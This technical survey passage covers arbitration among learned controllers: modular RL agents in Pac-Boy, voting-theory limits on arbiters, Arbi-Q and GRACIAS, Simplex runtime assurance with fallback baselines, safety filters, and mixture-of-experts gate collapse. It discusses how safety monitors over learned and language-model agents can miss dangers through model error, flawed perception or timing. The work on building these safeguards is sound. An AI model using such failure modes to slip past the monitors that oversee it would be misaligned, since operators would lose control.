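Laroche and colleagues compared the three on Pac-Boy, a simplified Ms. Pac-Man. The maze has 76 positions, and 75 of them each have a 50% chance of starting with a fruit. Two ghosts move at random. Eating a fruit earns 1 point and touching a ghost loses 10. A game ends when the fruit is gone or after 300 steps. A perfect player would average 37.5 points and a random one about −80. The game has about 10²⁸ states, but an agent responsible for one fruit only has to track which of the 76 positions Pac-Boy is in. There is one agent for each possible fruit and one for each ghost. About half the fruits are present when a game starts,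 so about 40 agents are active.

| Planning | Discount | Score for waiting in the two-goal example | Result in Pac-Boy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | 0.9 | 1.8 | Goes to the centre and stays until a ghost comes close |
| Egocentric | 0.4 | 0.8 | Near-optimal |
| Agnostic | 0.9 | 0.86 | Decent score, but rarely eats all the fruit |
| Empathic | 0.9 | 0.9 | Near-optimal |

DQN, a standard deep reinforcement-learning method that learned the whole game at once, stopped improving at around 20 points. Empathic planning converged in every experiment, although there was no guarantee that it would. Short-sighted egocentric agents did slightly better and finished games about 20 turns sooner, partly because heading for the nearest fruit is nearly the best strategy in this game. But they were more sensitive to noise. When Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, empathic agents facing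 ten times as much noise still did better than short-sighted egocentric ones. At a discount of 0.4, a fruit six moves away adds only about 0.01 to an estimate, which was the standard deviation of the weaker noise.

A separate test suggests why splitting up the task can help despite the flaw. On a 5 × 5 grid with five fruits, Laroche and colleagues calculated exact state values for the whole task and for egocentric agents. An agent following the exact whole-task values did much better. But when they trained neural networks to predict the values from only 1,000 examples, the egocentric values gave the better policy because they were easier to learn.

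With egocentric planning, an avoidance agent's values are also calculated as if it will choose every action from the next step on, so it rates a position beside a ghost as harmless as long as there is a way out. In Pac-Boy this helped the system collect fruit near the ghosts. In the first version of the paper, Laroche and colleagues report very good results from combining egocentric ghost agents with empathic fruit agents. But the approach depends on the arbiter following the avoidance agent at the last possible moment. It does so in Pac-Boy because a penalty of 10 outweighs the fruit nearby. With a smaller penalty, or more agents favoring other actions, the other agents' values could outweigh the avoidance agent's just when its estimate registered the danger.

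Empathic planning avoids this but makes the agents harder to reuse. Each agent's estimates depend on the arbiter's choices, which depend on all the other agents. If an engineer replaces one agent, the others' estimates become out of date and those agents have to learn again, whereas egocentric agents can stay as they are.

### When the agents use different scales

A second problem with reusing agents is that their rewards may be on different scales. In Simpkins and Isbell's bunny world, the food agent gets 1 for eating and loses 0.1 for each step without food. The wolf agent loses 1 for meeting the wolf and gets 0.1 for each step without meeting it. Suppose the programmer replaces the wolf agent with someone else's, whose rewards are ten times as large. On its own, the new agent behaves like the old one, because multiplying all its rewards by ten doesn't change which action it prefers. But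 when the arbiter adds the agents' values together, the new agent's values count ten times as much, and the bunny nearly stops looking for food. Smaller rewards can have the opposite effect. If the warehouse robot's avoidance agent had used rewards a tenth of the size, the three sums would have been 8.8, 7.9 and 4, and the robot would have kept its speed.

No rule for combining the agents' preferences avoids this without giving up something else. *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming* (Bhat, Isbell and Mateas, 2006) derives this result from Arrow's theorem about voting, treating the agents as voters and the actions as options on the ballot. With three or more actions, no arbiter can meet all five conditions below, which follow Simpkins and Isbell's presentation with two clarifications. For each condition, the last column gives a rule that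 breaks only that one.

| Condition | Requirement | A rule that breaks only this one |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | The rule works for any set of agents | Taking the median preference, if all options lie on a line |
| Unanimity | If every agent prefers A, the arbiter takes A | Always stopping |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The choice between A and B depends only on how the agents rate A and B | Ranked voting with points |
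| Scale invariance | Multiplying one agent's values by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, changes nothing | Adding up Q-values |
| Non-dictatorship | No agent always gets its way | Always obeying one agent |

Simpkins and Isbell describe independence as a property of each agent's preferences, but in Arrow's theorem it restricts the arbiter. They also describe scale invariance only in terms of scaling Q-values, whereas the condition here also covers adding a constant. If it covered only multiplication, an arbiter whose agents' values were all positive could satisfy it by multiplying those values together for each action and choosing the action with the largest product. Making one agent's values ten times larger would make every product ten times larger, so the same action would win.

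A designer can sometimes give up universality without losing much. Suppose an odd number of agents are choosing a speed, and each has a preferred speed and likes others less the further they are from it. The arbiter can then take the median preferred speed, whatever scales the agents use. This doesn't work for steering around a pallet, because left and right are both good choices but the middle would hit the pallet. A safety filter gives up unanimity on purpose, so that it can block an action even when every learned policy prefers it.

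Giving up independence allows ranked voting, but the winner can then depend on which other actions are available. Suppose three agents rank the actions A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, with 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second. B wins with 7 points to A's 6. If C, which no agent ranks first, is not available, A beats B by three votes to two.

Rescaling each agent's values to run from 0 to 1 over the available actions, the obvious fix, has the same weakness. If an agent values two actions at 5 and 4, the rescaled values are 1 and 0. If a third action valued at −95 is added, they become 1, 0.99 and 0. One disastrous option makes the agent appear nearly indifferent between the other two.

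The theorem is no obstacle if the agents share one reward scale, so that a unit of reward is worth the same for every agent. Multiplying an agent's values by ten then means that its goal matters ten times as much, and the arbiter should respond to the change. Scale invariance is therefore unnecessary, and the plain sum meets the other four conditions. Pac-Boy works this way because the fruit and ghost rewards are all parts of one game score. But an arbiter that adds Q-values has to solve both the scale problem and the overestimation problem, because Pac-Boy had attractors despite its shared scale, and empathic planning doesn't make scales comparable.

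The agents also need to share a discount factor. Suppose one agent discounts at 0.5 per step and another at 0.9, and that in ten steps the robot can earn either 3 for the first agent or 1 for the second. Ten steps away, the first option is worth 0.003 and the second 0.35, so the arbiter plans to take the second. When the robot gets there, the values are 3 and 1, and the arbiter switches to the first.

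### An arbiter with its own reward

Bhat and colleagues proposed giving up non-dictatorship. According to Simpkins (2017), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*, they argued for a "benevolent dictator", a special component that makes the decision, but did not specify an algorithm for it. Simpkins and Isbell provide an algorithm, called Arbi-Q.

The arbiter in Arbi-Q is a reinforcement learner whose actions are the agents it can choose. At each step it picks an agent, and the robot executes that agent's preferred action. The arbiter then uses its own reward to update its estimate of how good it was to pick that agent in that state, and each agent uses its own reward to update its Q-value for the executed action. The arbiter doesn't use the agents' Q-values, so their scales can't affect its choice.

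Simpkins and Isbell write that the other conditions will still hold "by Arrow's theorem", but the theorem shows only that all five can't hold together. Their claim is nevertheless right for a trained arbiter. In any given state, its choice of which agent to obey is fixed before the agents express their preferences. That agent is therefore a dictator in that state, and obeying a dictator satisfies the other four conditions. Control still passes between agents as the state changes, so the arbiter obeys the wolf agent when the wolf is nearby and the food agent otherwise.

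The experiment compared Arbi-Q with an arbiter that sums the Q-values of agents that learn with Sarsa. Simpkins and Isbell scored each step 1 if the bunny ate, 0 if it met the wolf, and 0.5 otherwise. They paused learning 100 times during each run to measure the average score per step over 1,000 episodes. With the original rewards, the two methods reached similar scores. Multiplying the wolf agent's rewards by ten made the summing arbiter settle at a clearly lower score but didn't change Arbi-Q's result. Arbi-Q also did equally well when its agents used Q-learning, because it relies only on their preferred actions.

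The experiment shows that an arbiter that sums the agents' value estimates performs noticeably worse when their scales don't match. It is weaker evidence for Arbi-Q, which is designed to be unaffected by rescaling. Arbi-Q's reward was also the score used in the evaluation, which the summing arbiter wasn't trained on.

Gupta and colleagues are more critical. They point out that the published learning curves for the two methods have different horizontal scales, and that Arbi-Q learned orders of magnitude more slowly. In their own tests on a bunny world, a racing game and the Atari game Qbert, Arbi-Q was slow and settled on inferior policies. They attribute this to the loss of compromise between the agents. In their bunny world, the predator follows the bunny almost all the time, so the bunny may get eaten whenever the food agent is in control and ignores the food whenever the predator agent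 is.

Their alternative, GRACIAS, goes back to adding Q-values, but its arbiter learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each agent in each state:

$$\arg\max_a \sum_j w_j(s)\, Q_j(s,a)$$

The arbiter learns the weights from a reward for the whole task. Equal weights give the plain sum, while a weight of 1 for one agent and 0 for the rest amounts to choosing that agent, as Arbi-Q does. When the agents' reward scales didn't match, GRACIAS learned good policies faster than the other methods in all three games. Gupta and colleagues had picked scales on which the plain sum did badly, so the size of that gap is weak evidence of how often the problem comes up. With well-matched scales, the plain sum did as well as GRACIAS in the two simpler games. In Qbert, the plain sum never learned a good policy, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to its fixed weights. But the agents it combined used egocentric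 Q-learning, so overestimated sums may have contributed.

The agents in GRACIAS are also egocentric, and Gupta and colleagues rely on the weights to compensate. In the two-goal example, this works only if the weights are very uneven. Moving towards goal 1 scores $w_1$ and waiting scores $0.9\,(w_1 + w_2)$, so the robot moves towards goal 1 only if $w_1$ is more than nine times $w_2$. The arbiter has to come close to obeying a single agent, as Arbi-Q does, to escape the attractor.

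If someone can write a reward for the whole task, a single agent can be trained on it without an arbiter. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, a single deep reinforcement learner eventually reached about the same quality as GRACIAS, but GRACIAS learned faster and could start with already-trained agents. Arbi-Q may reduce the size of the value table only modestly. If its arbiter has to see the full state, it needs one value per agent in each state, while a single learner needs one per action, so with two agents and four actions the table is only halved.

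Someone has to write the arbiter's reward in both systems, and Simpkins and Isbell admit that it is not obvious how. They suggest asking why each agent's goal matters (the bunny eats and avoids the wolf in order to live longer) or thinking of the reward as the score in a video game. Their reward, like Staples's, assigns a numerical value to harm. Being eaten lowers the bunny's reward by 0.5 relative to an ordinary step, as much as a meal raises it. This may be acceptable here because an eaten bunny reappears elsewhere on the grid.

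## Falling back from a learned policy to a trusted baseline

A person hit by a warehouse robot may not recover, and no number of delivered bins makes up for that. In Simplex, the architecture Lui Sha described in 2001, the arbiter lets the learned policy act only while the baseline policy could still take over and keep the system safe, rather than weighing harm against performance. Engineers call designs of this kind *runtime assurance* because the safety check runs while the system operates, in addition to any testing beforehand.

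### How the switch works

A Simplex system has a high-performance controller (often a neural network), a baseline policy simple enough to analyse, and an arbiter, also called a decision module or safety monitor. The arbiter relies on the *recoverable set*, the states from which the baseline policy can still keep the system safe. Engineers usually work out a cautious estimate of this set before the system runs.

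In each control cycle, the learned policy proposes an action and the arbiter predicts the state that would follow. If that state is in the recoverable set, the system executes the action. Otherwise, the baseline takes over while the system is still in the set, and keeps control until the state is well inside it. The learned policy then resumes control. The arbiter doesn't use predicted reward to make these decisions, so a bad learned policy makes the system slow or clumsy but, if the argument holds, not dangerous.

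Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system for a Furuta pendulum, a pole that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven horizontal arm and falls over unless the motor keeps correcting it. A small neural network normally does the balancing. The baseline is a standard linear controller, whose motor command is a weighted sum of the errors in the two angles and their speeds. Nesti and colleagues approximated its recoverable set by an ellipsoid around the upright position, which reduces the arbiter's test to one number:

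$$I(x) = x^{\top} P x$$

Here $x$ holds the two angles and their speeds, and the matrix $P$ sets the shape of the ellipsoid. The index is 0 when the pole stands upright and still, and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The baseline takes over when the index reaches 1 and gives control back when it falls below 0.1. The gap between these thresholds prevents rapid switching, which can itself cause instability. In one demonstration, after a strong push, the network was driving the pole towards a fall. The baseline took over and steadied the pole, and then the network resumed control.

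### Switching while stopping is still possible

Suppose the warehouse robot is moving at 2 m/s towards a pallet, and the baseline does nothing but brake, at $b$ = 1 m/s². At speed $v$ the robot needs $v^2/2b$ to stop, which is 2 metres here. The recoverable set therefore contains every combination of speed and distance $d$ for which

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

The robot can still stop in time when the pallet is 2.1 metres away. Suppose the learned policy then outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s², and the arbiter chooses between the policies every tenth of a second. By the next decision, the robot would be moving at 2.1 m/s with 1.895 metres left, but it would need 2.205 metres to stop. If the arbiter switched to the baseline only then, the robot would still hit the pallet at about 0.8 m/s, even under full braking. If the robot held its speed for that tenth of a second instead of accelerating,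 and then braked fully, it would still hit the pallet at 0.45 m/s.

| Proposed action at 2 m/s | Smallest distance at which the arbiter can allow it |
|---|---|
| Brake at 1 m/s² | 2.00 m |
| Hold speed | 2.20 m |
| Accelerate at 1 m/s² | 2.41 m |

An arbiter that looks only at the current state has to switch to the baseline at 2.41 metres, because it must allow for the learned policy's worst possible action before the next check. An arbiter that predicts the result of each proposed action can let the robot hold its speed until 2.20 metres. A simple rule such as "stop when something comes within two metres" works at 1.5 m/s but reacts too late at this speed.

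### What the safety argument assumes

If the system starts in the recoverable set, every cycle keeps it there, because either the arbiter has checked the next state or the baseline is in control. This argument needs five premises:

1. The baseline keeps the system safe from every state in the recoverable set.
2. The arbiter measures the current state correctly.
3. The arbiter predicts the next state within known error bounds.
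4. The switch takes effect in time.
5. The world stays within the model that engineers used to compute the set.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) proves a version of the argument for a single decision. Its arbiter executes the learned system's action if it passes a reliable check, and a verified safe action otherwise, so every action it executes meets the safety constraints. The proof carries over to the next decision only if the constraints include staying in the recoverable set. If the only constraint were "don't touch the pallet in the next tenth of a second", the arbiter would allow accelerating at 2.1 metres, and one step later no safe action would be left.

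Engineers derive the recoverable set from a model of the system, and the model can be wrong. If a wet floor cuts the robot's braking to 0.7 m/s², it needs 2.86 metres to stop from 2 m/s instead of 2 metres. There is no formula for the pendulum's exact recoverable set. Nesti and colleagues tested their ellipsoid by simulating the baseline from many points on its boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5 percent. The baseline didn't fail from any of these points, but they acknowledge that sampling can't provide an absolute guarantee.

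Measurement errors can mislead the arbiter. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a speed sensor that reads 5 percent low makes the arbiter underestimate the distance by about 10 percent. Other errors are harder to bound. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point out that if a perception system leaves a pedestrian out of its description of the scene, all later reasoning can be formally correct but rest on a false description. Designers may also have to choose which error to risk. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, estimated the curvature of a robot's path by fitting a circle to nearby waypoints. Using many waypoints smooths out noise but can underestimate a sharp bend, so the arbiter may miss a danger, while using few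 catches the bend but triggers needless overrides. They used few in an idealized simulation and many on the real robot.

On the pendulum, Nesti and colleagues tested only the current state and left out the prediction step, which they note is required for a guarantee. They justify this by saying that the timing was tight, the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true set, and no failures occurred in their experiments. That may be reasonable for a pendulum in a laboratory, but it relies on experience for a step that should be proved.

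Jäger and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much this premise matters. Their robot, designed for tasks such as parcel delivery, had to stay within 1 metre of its path. In the tests, the controller under supervision periodically turned the wrong way, and the arbiter had to hand control to a verified path-following baseline. In 4,000 simulated runs that used exactly the equations behind the recoverable set, looking one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough to keep the robot within 0.982 metres of its path. They then ran the same arbiter in a more realistic simulator that includes wheel slip, and on the physical robot. The table gives the largest deviation across all configurations tested on circular tracks.

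| How far ahead the arbiter predicts | Simulator with wheel slip | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the physical tests also included sharper curves and pairs of baselines. Still, a setting that worked in every idealized run let the real robot get more than 11 metres off course. The equations left out wheel slip, actuator delay and limits on acceleration. Predicting further ahead compensated by triggering the switch earlier, but Jäger and colleagues found the right horizon by trial, so the evidence that the physical robot is safe comes from tests rather than the original proof.

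Jäger and colleagues also ran the robot on an urban track under a neural network trained to imitate a human driver, with a horizon of 0.6 seconds. The robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path in all three runs, and the arbiter intervened three times in total, not counting switches caused by jumps in the data at the start and end of the route. The researchers describe this as guaranteeing physical safety, but three runs at a setting they had not included in the fault tests are too little evidence for that claim.

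The pendulum's motor needs a new command every 4 milliseconds. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest round trip to the neural network and back took 3.976 milliseconds, leaving almost no time to spare. Late output from the network need not be dangerous, because the arbiter also checks that the output is fresh and can use the baseline if it isn't. Delays in the arbiter or the baseline would be dangerous, so Nesti and colleagues ran both, along with the sensors and motor control, in a separate virtual machine that the network's software can't interfere with. In Jäger and colleagues' robot, the arbiter took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, out of 50 available. The worst times for both systems are only the slowest observed, so slower ones remain possible.

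The braking calculation treats the pallet as stationary. If a person is walking towards the robot at 1.4 m/s instead, they cover 2.8 metres in the 2 seconds the robot needs to stop, so the baseline must start braking when the person is 4.8 metres away. Bansal and colleagues assume that all obstacles are stationary and all sensors work. They note that the guarantee also covers obstacles moving away from the car, such as traffic ahead on a divided highway, but not crossing traffic or pedestrians who step into the road.

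### Ways to decide when to switch

Engineers can compute the recoverable set in advance, as Nesti and colleagues did. The run-time test is then very fast (computing the pendulum's index took less than 0.4 microseconds), but a simple shape such as an ellipsoid leaves out many recoverable states, so the arbiter overrides the learned policy more often than safety requires.

*Real-time reachability* does the safety computation while the system is running. In every cycle, the arbiter computes all the states the system could reach over the next few seconds, given the uncertainty about its current state and surroundings. It switches to the baseline if any of those states is unsafe or beyond recovery. Because this method ignores situations that can't arise soon, it can permit more of the learned policy's actions. But the exact set of reachable states usually has a complicated, curved shape, which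 the computer has to enclose in a simpler, larger one at every step. The extra states accumulate and make long predictions too cautious. The calculation may also not finish before the next command is due.

Jäger and colleagues combine the two. They computed a separate recoverable set in advance for each of many narrow ranges of path curvature. At run time, the arbiter uses only the states common to the sets for every range the robot could meet before it finishes recovering, so on a straight stretch it can ignore limits that apply only in tight bends. Computing the sets took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the baseline, even though the state has only two variables, distance from the path and heading error. The researchers leave systems with more variables to future work.

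A *barrier condition* limits how fast the system may use up its safety margin. For the braking robot the margin is $h = d - v^2/2b$, and the condition is

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -k h$$

where an engineer chooses $k$. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large but must stop shrinking when it reaches zero. If $u$ is the robot's acceleration, the margin changes at the rate $-v(1 + u/b)$, so the condition becomes

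$$u \le b\left(\frac{k h}{v} - 1\right)$$

With $k$ = 4 per second and a speed of 2 m/s, the robot may accelerate at 1 m/s² when the pallet is 3 metres away. At 2.5 metres, it may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 2.25 metres, it must brake at 0.5 m/s² or more, and at 2 metres it must brake fully.

### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

Barrier conditions usually serve in safety filters that change the proposed action as little as possible. If the learned policy proposes acceleration $u_L$, the filter executes

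$$\arg\min_u \; |u - u_L| \quad \text{such that the next state is recoverable}$$

At 2.1 metres from the pallet, a Simplex arbiter that rejects the proposal to accelerate would brake at the full 1 m/s². A filter that looks one step ahead would brake at about 0.5 m/s², just enough to keep the robot in the recoverable set. The robot would then have no margin and would have to brake fully from the next step on. A minimal correction can therefore lead to a harsh one later. The barrier condition reduces this problem by starting the correction earlier.

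Filters interrupt the task less, but Jäger and colleagues give several reasons to prefer a switch on small computers. For complicated systems, the filter has to solve a hard optimization problem in every cycle, and the solver may finish late or find no solution. Near the edge of the safe region, small fluctuations can turn the correction on and off rapidly, which makes the motion jerky and wears out the motors. Finding a valid barrier function for a nonlinear system with limited actuators is also an open problem.

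Let $V$ be the largest set of states from which some policy, not necessarily the baseline, can keep the system safe indefinitely against every disturbance included in the model. A *perfect safety filter* passes an action if every state the action could lead to is in $V$, and otherwise substitutes an action that keeps the system in $V$. It therefore blocks exactly the actions that could make an accident unavoidable.

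For a robot that can only speed up and slow down, the one-step braking check is perfect, since no policy can stop the robot sooner than full braking does. If the robot could also steer round the pallet, the same check would be too strict, because it would block an action that leaves the robot 1.5 metres away at 2 m/s even if there was still time to swerve. A Simplex arbiter with a single baseline is therefore perfect only if that baseline can recover from every state from which recovery is possible. The model must also be accurate, since on the wet floor the braking check would pass actions that lead to a collision.

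Verifying several baselines can bring a filter closer to perfect, since each may recover from states that the others can't. Jäger and colleagues paired a slow path-following controller, which has a larger recoverable set, with a faster one that brings the robot back to the path sooner. Their arbiter allows an action if at least one baseline could recover from the result. In the idealized simulation, the robot was on average 0.44 metres off the path when the arbiter switched, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres for the two baselines alone, so the pair gave the supervised controller slightly more room. On the physical robot with a horizon of 0.5 seconds, each baseline alone kept the robot within 1 metre of the path, but the pair exceeded that limit three times because the extra room left too little margin for the real robot. Those violations occurred when the faster baseline took over directly.

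The second system of Nesti and colleagues is partly a filter. A neural network steers a small rover along a 20-metre corridor course, using distances from a LiDAR, a laser range sensor. As an obstacle gets closer, the arbiter caps the speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and finally stops the rover until a human operator lets the network resume. Nesti and colleagues set the distance for each step by experiment, because the wheels slip on the corridor floor. The rover avoided a collision when they drove it at a wall at nearly its top speed of 3 m/s. When they threw a cardboard box in its path, the arbiter triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, and the rover finished the course after the arbiter capped its speed several times.

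Nesti and colleagues reduced the safety distances at the sides to avoid constant false alarms in a corridor only two metres wide. They justify this by noting that the network's output can't exceed 1 m/s. But the safety argument then depends on a property of the untrusted controller, and the simulated attack removed that property. The rover got through that run, and the experiments show that the switching works, but Nesti and colleagues illustrate their tests with individual runs and report no failure rates.

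### When the safety check relies on learned perception

A car can't brake for an obstacle that its safety check doesn't detect. Perception Simplex, the earlier design that Bansal and colleagues extend, runs a conventional LiDAR detector beside the learned one. Its designers proved that the conventional detector finds any obstacle at distance $x$ whose height is at least $kx + b$, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With made-up values of $k$ = 0.01 and $b$ = 0.1 metres, the detector is guaranteed to find an obstacle half a metre high from 40 metres away. Ignoring delays, a car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² stops in 40 metres, so the detector's range determines a safe top speed.

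If the learned detector misses an obstacle and the conventional one finds it, the car brakes to a full stop. But the conventional detector has no information about lanes, so the car also stops for harmless objects beside its lane. Bansal and colleagues therefore let the safety check use the lane boundaries that the learned system detects. The car brakes for obstacles in its own lane, releases the throttle without braking for those in adjacent lanes, and ignores the rest. Safety standards normally prohibit a safety check from using such unverified output.

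They justify this by arguing that lane detection and obstacle detection are independent, meaning that neither uses the other's output. If the learned obstacle detector fails while lane detection works, the safety check still catches the error, so the original guarantee holds. If both detectors fail, neither design guarantees anything, but the risks differ. Let $f_1$ be the probability that a lane error causes a dangerous decision, $f_2$ the probability that a missed obstacle does, and $f_3$ the probability that a lane error makes the safety check give the wrong result. The last column uses invented values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5.

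| Design | Probability of a dangerous decision when both fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | $f_1 + f_2 - f_1 f_2$ | 55% |
| Perception Simplex | $f_1$ | 10% |
| With learned lane boundaries | $f_1 + f_2 f_3 - f_1 f_2 f_3$ | 32.5% |

Bansal and colleagues accept this extra risk in exchange for fewer needless stops, arguing that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often both detectors fail together, which their analysis doesn't estimate. Two detectors can meet the paper's definition of independence and still tend to fail at the same time. In the main experiments, both outputs come from one end-to-end driving model that uses the same cameras and LiDAR, so low sun or an unusual road could make both fail at once, which is called a common-cause failure.

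Researchers made the learned system miss a parked obstacle in a driving simulator, with 10 runs for each design. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the learned system alone collided every time, while both safety designs, Perception Simplex and a version with lane boundaries, always stopped. When the obstacle was beside the lane, the car didn't need to brake, but Perception Simplex still stopped short of the goal in 9 of 10 runs. The version with lane boundaries reached the goal in 7 of 10. The researchers assumed correct lane detection, so the tests measured the benefit of using lane boundaries but not the harm from detecting them incorrectly.

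In a separate experiment, the safety check sent a route planner the missed obstacle's location and let it propose a new action before braking. The car completed 29 of 39 runs, because the planner sometimes changed lanes early enough to avoid an emergency stop. Allowing a second proposal adds no risk as long as it has to pass the same check.

### Tasks without a verified baseline

Simplex requires a verified baseline, and many tasks lack one. Nobody has a simple, proven program for negotiating a contract or looking after a patient, for example. Zheng and colleagues want to put a Simplex layer around large general-purpose models that control machines. They concede that fully verifying such models is a remote prospect, and that for many open-ended tasks it is hard even to specify what to verify.

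The baseline doesn't always have to do the task. Sometimes it only has to keep the system safe, for example by braking, hovering or slowing down. This works well for a warehouse robot, which can stop in an aisle with little disruption, but less well where stopping is itself dangerous. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, and a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash. A pump can usually stop delivering a painkiller safely, but not a drug that keeps the patient's heart working. In such cases the baseline has to carry out part of the task, which makes it much harder to verify.

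Zheng and colleagues also separate a model's capability from its authority. A model may propose anything, but its proposals take effect only within limits that a simpler component can check. For a language-model agent that manages files, one limit would be to allow only changes that a backup can undo. Restoring the backup is then the baseline, and it works from every permitted state. But an email to a customer can't be recalled, and there is no formula for deciding which emails are harmful. The limits protect only against harms that someone has managed to specify. Zheng and colleagues also stress that a threshold found by testing, such as a maximum level of uncertainty, is useful evidence but not a formal guarantee.

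When no single baseline is good enough, engineers can provide several fallbacks. Spieker and colleagues, whose Pac-Man arbiter checks each command before executing it, recommend trying them in order. If the preferred component fails the check, the arbiter can try a second copy of it (which helps only if its output varies), then try a more conservative method for the same task, then repeat the last command, and finally use a simple last resort. They report that such checks and fallbacks significantly reduced accident risk in driving simulations. In their Pac-Man example, a bug disables the component that looks for dots, the arbiter rejects a random move into a wall, and Pac-Man stays where he is.

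The last resort runs without a check. In a Simplex system it would need the strongest proof, because safety depends on it when the other components fail. Staying in place is safe while the ghosts are far away, as they are in the example, but not when one is in the next cell. An emergency stop is also safe only in some situations. The arbiter can guarantee safety only if it switches to the last resort while that still works. Checking the preferred components' commands doesn't ensure this unless the check also tests whether the last resort would still work after each command.

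The remaining option is to use an unverified baseline and give up the guarantee. In *Stepping Out of the Shadows*, Gassert and Althoff (2024) trained a reinforcement learner alongside a conventional controller that performs reasonably well. In their test, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat square, usually with an obstacle present. The conventional controller headed straight for the goal and got stuck whenever the obstacle was in the way. In one version of the system, the arbiter compares the learner's own value estimates for the two proposed actions and executes the action with the higher estimate. The combined system can outperform both the learner and the controller, because the learner needs to take over only where the controller does badly.

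The arrangement resembles Simplex but doesn't provide comparable protection. The value estimates come from the component that is still learning, so an overestimate of its own action's value is enough to take control from the baseline. The test also posed no safety risk, because an agent that tried to move through the obstacle stayed where it was.

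## Mixtures of experts and ensembles as a source of safety

When no verified baseline exists, engineers sometimes run several learned policies together, hoping that each will make up for the others' mistakes. They can combine the policies in a mixture of experts, or train an ensemble and treat disagreement between its members as a warning.

### Training the gate and the experts

Each expert $i$ proposes an action $a_i$. The gate is a network that computes a score $g_i(s)$ for each expert from the state $s$, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

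$$p_i(s) = \frac{e^{g_i(s)}}{\sum_j e^{g_j(s)}}, \qquad a = \sum_i p_i(s)\, a_i(s)$$

Staples's agent used the same arithmetic, but there each controller supplied its own score. The executed action always lies between the proposals.

Engineers can train the gate and experts together. In *Generalist AI Control*, Agyei and Sarhadi (2026) trained one network to control 25 different systems, including a small quadcopter and a model of a Boeing 747, by imitating a conventional controller designed for each. Training compares only the blended command with the conventional one, so each expert's own output can be wrong. If the right command is 1, two equally weighted experts can output 3 and −1 without penalty because they average to 1. If the gate later puts all its weight on one of them, the system executes a badly wrong command.

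Carius, Farshidian and Hutter (2020), in *MPC-Net*, avoid this by scoring each expert separately. If $\ell$ is the loss (the error that training tries to reduce), they minimize the first of these expressions instead of the second:

$$\sum_i p_i\, \ell(a_i) \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad \ell\Big(\sum_i p_i a_i\Big)$$

They trained a controller for a four-legged robot this way, using data equivalent to about nine minutes of walking under a slower, optimizing controller. The gate used three of its eight experts for trotting and four for walking, and it switched between them exactly when feet touched or left the ground. The mixture violated the motion constraints less than a single network did. But those constraints only require that a foot in the air exerts no force and a foot on the ground doesn't slide. They concern whether a movement is physically possible, so the result isn't evidence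 that the robot is safe around people.

A third option is to train or design the experts first, leave them unchanged, and learn only the weights. Engineers can then test each expert alone, and some experts can be conventional controllers.

### Gate collapse

*Gate collapse* is a training failure in which one expert ends up with nearly all the work. The formula for training the gate shows how it can happen. With separately scored experts and a total loss of $L = \sum_i p_i \ell_i$, the slope of the loss with respect to expert $i$'s score is

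$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g_i} = p_i\,(\ell_i - L)$$

Gradient descent raises the score of an expert with a below-average loss, so that expert gains weight. Its updates are also multiplied by $p_i$, so more weight makes it learn faster, which lowers its loss further. An early lead due to luck can grow until the other experts have almost no weight. They then hardly learn, and their scores hardly change, so they rarely recover.

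For example, if two experts have scores of 5 and 0, softmax gives them weights of 0.993 and 0.007, so the second expert's updates are scaled down about 150 times more than the first's. Carius and colleagues suspected that softmax was leaving some of their experts untrained after an unlucky start. They instead squashed each score separately to between 0 and 1, then divided each result by their total. With the same two scores, this gives weights of 0.67 and 0.33. After this change, the number of experts in use varied less between training runs.

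Agyei and Sarhadi tested a version with five experts. One received 98 percent of the weight on the Boeing 747 and 95 percent on the quadcopter. Another received the largest weight, about 45 percent, on two other systems, and the remaining three had low weights on every system. Agyei and Sarhadi interpret this as specialization, but it is also a partial collapse onto two experts. They measured how closely the systems followed a target but did not measure safety.

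A gate that puts nearly all its weight on one expert at a time may still use different experts in different states, as the walking robot's gate did, so it hasn't necessarily collapsed. Engineers can detect a collapse by averaging each expert's weight over many states. A collapsed system has less redundancy than its number of experts suggests. The neglected experts are also untrained, so if the gate gives one of them weight in an unfamiliar state, that expert's output may be close to random.

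### When an average of safe actions is unsafe

Suppose one expert steers the warehouse robot 1 metre to the left of a pallet's centre and another steers it 1 metre to the right, and the robot must pass at least 0.8 metres from the centre to avoid the pallet. If the right-hand expert has weight $p$, the robot passes $2p - 1$ metres to the right of the centre. It therefore avoids the pallet only if $p$ is at least 0.9 or at most 0.1.

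Carius and colleagues use a similar example to argue for several experts, because forcing a single network to interpolate between two good routes around an obstacle can be catastrophic. But their mixture also outputs an average, so it avoids the obstacle only if the gate comes close to choosing one route. Scoring the experts separately doesn't solve this, since both can score perfectly while their average causes a collision.

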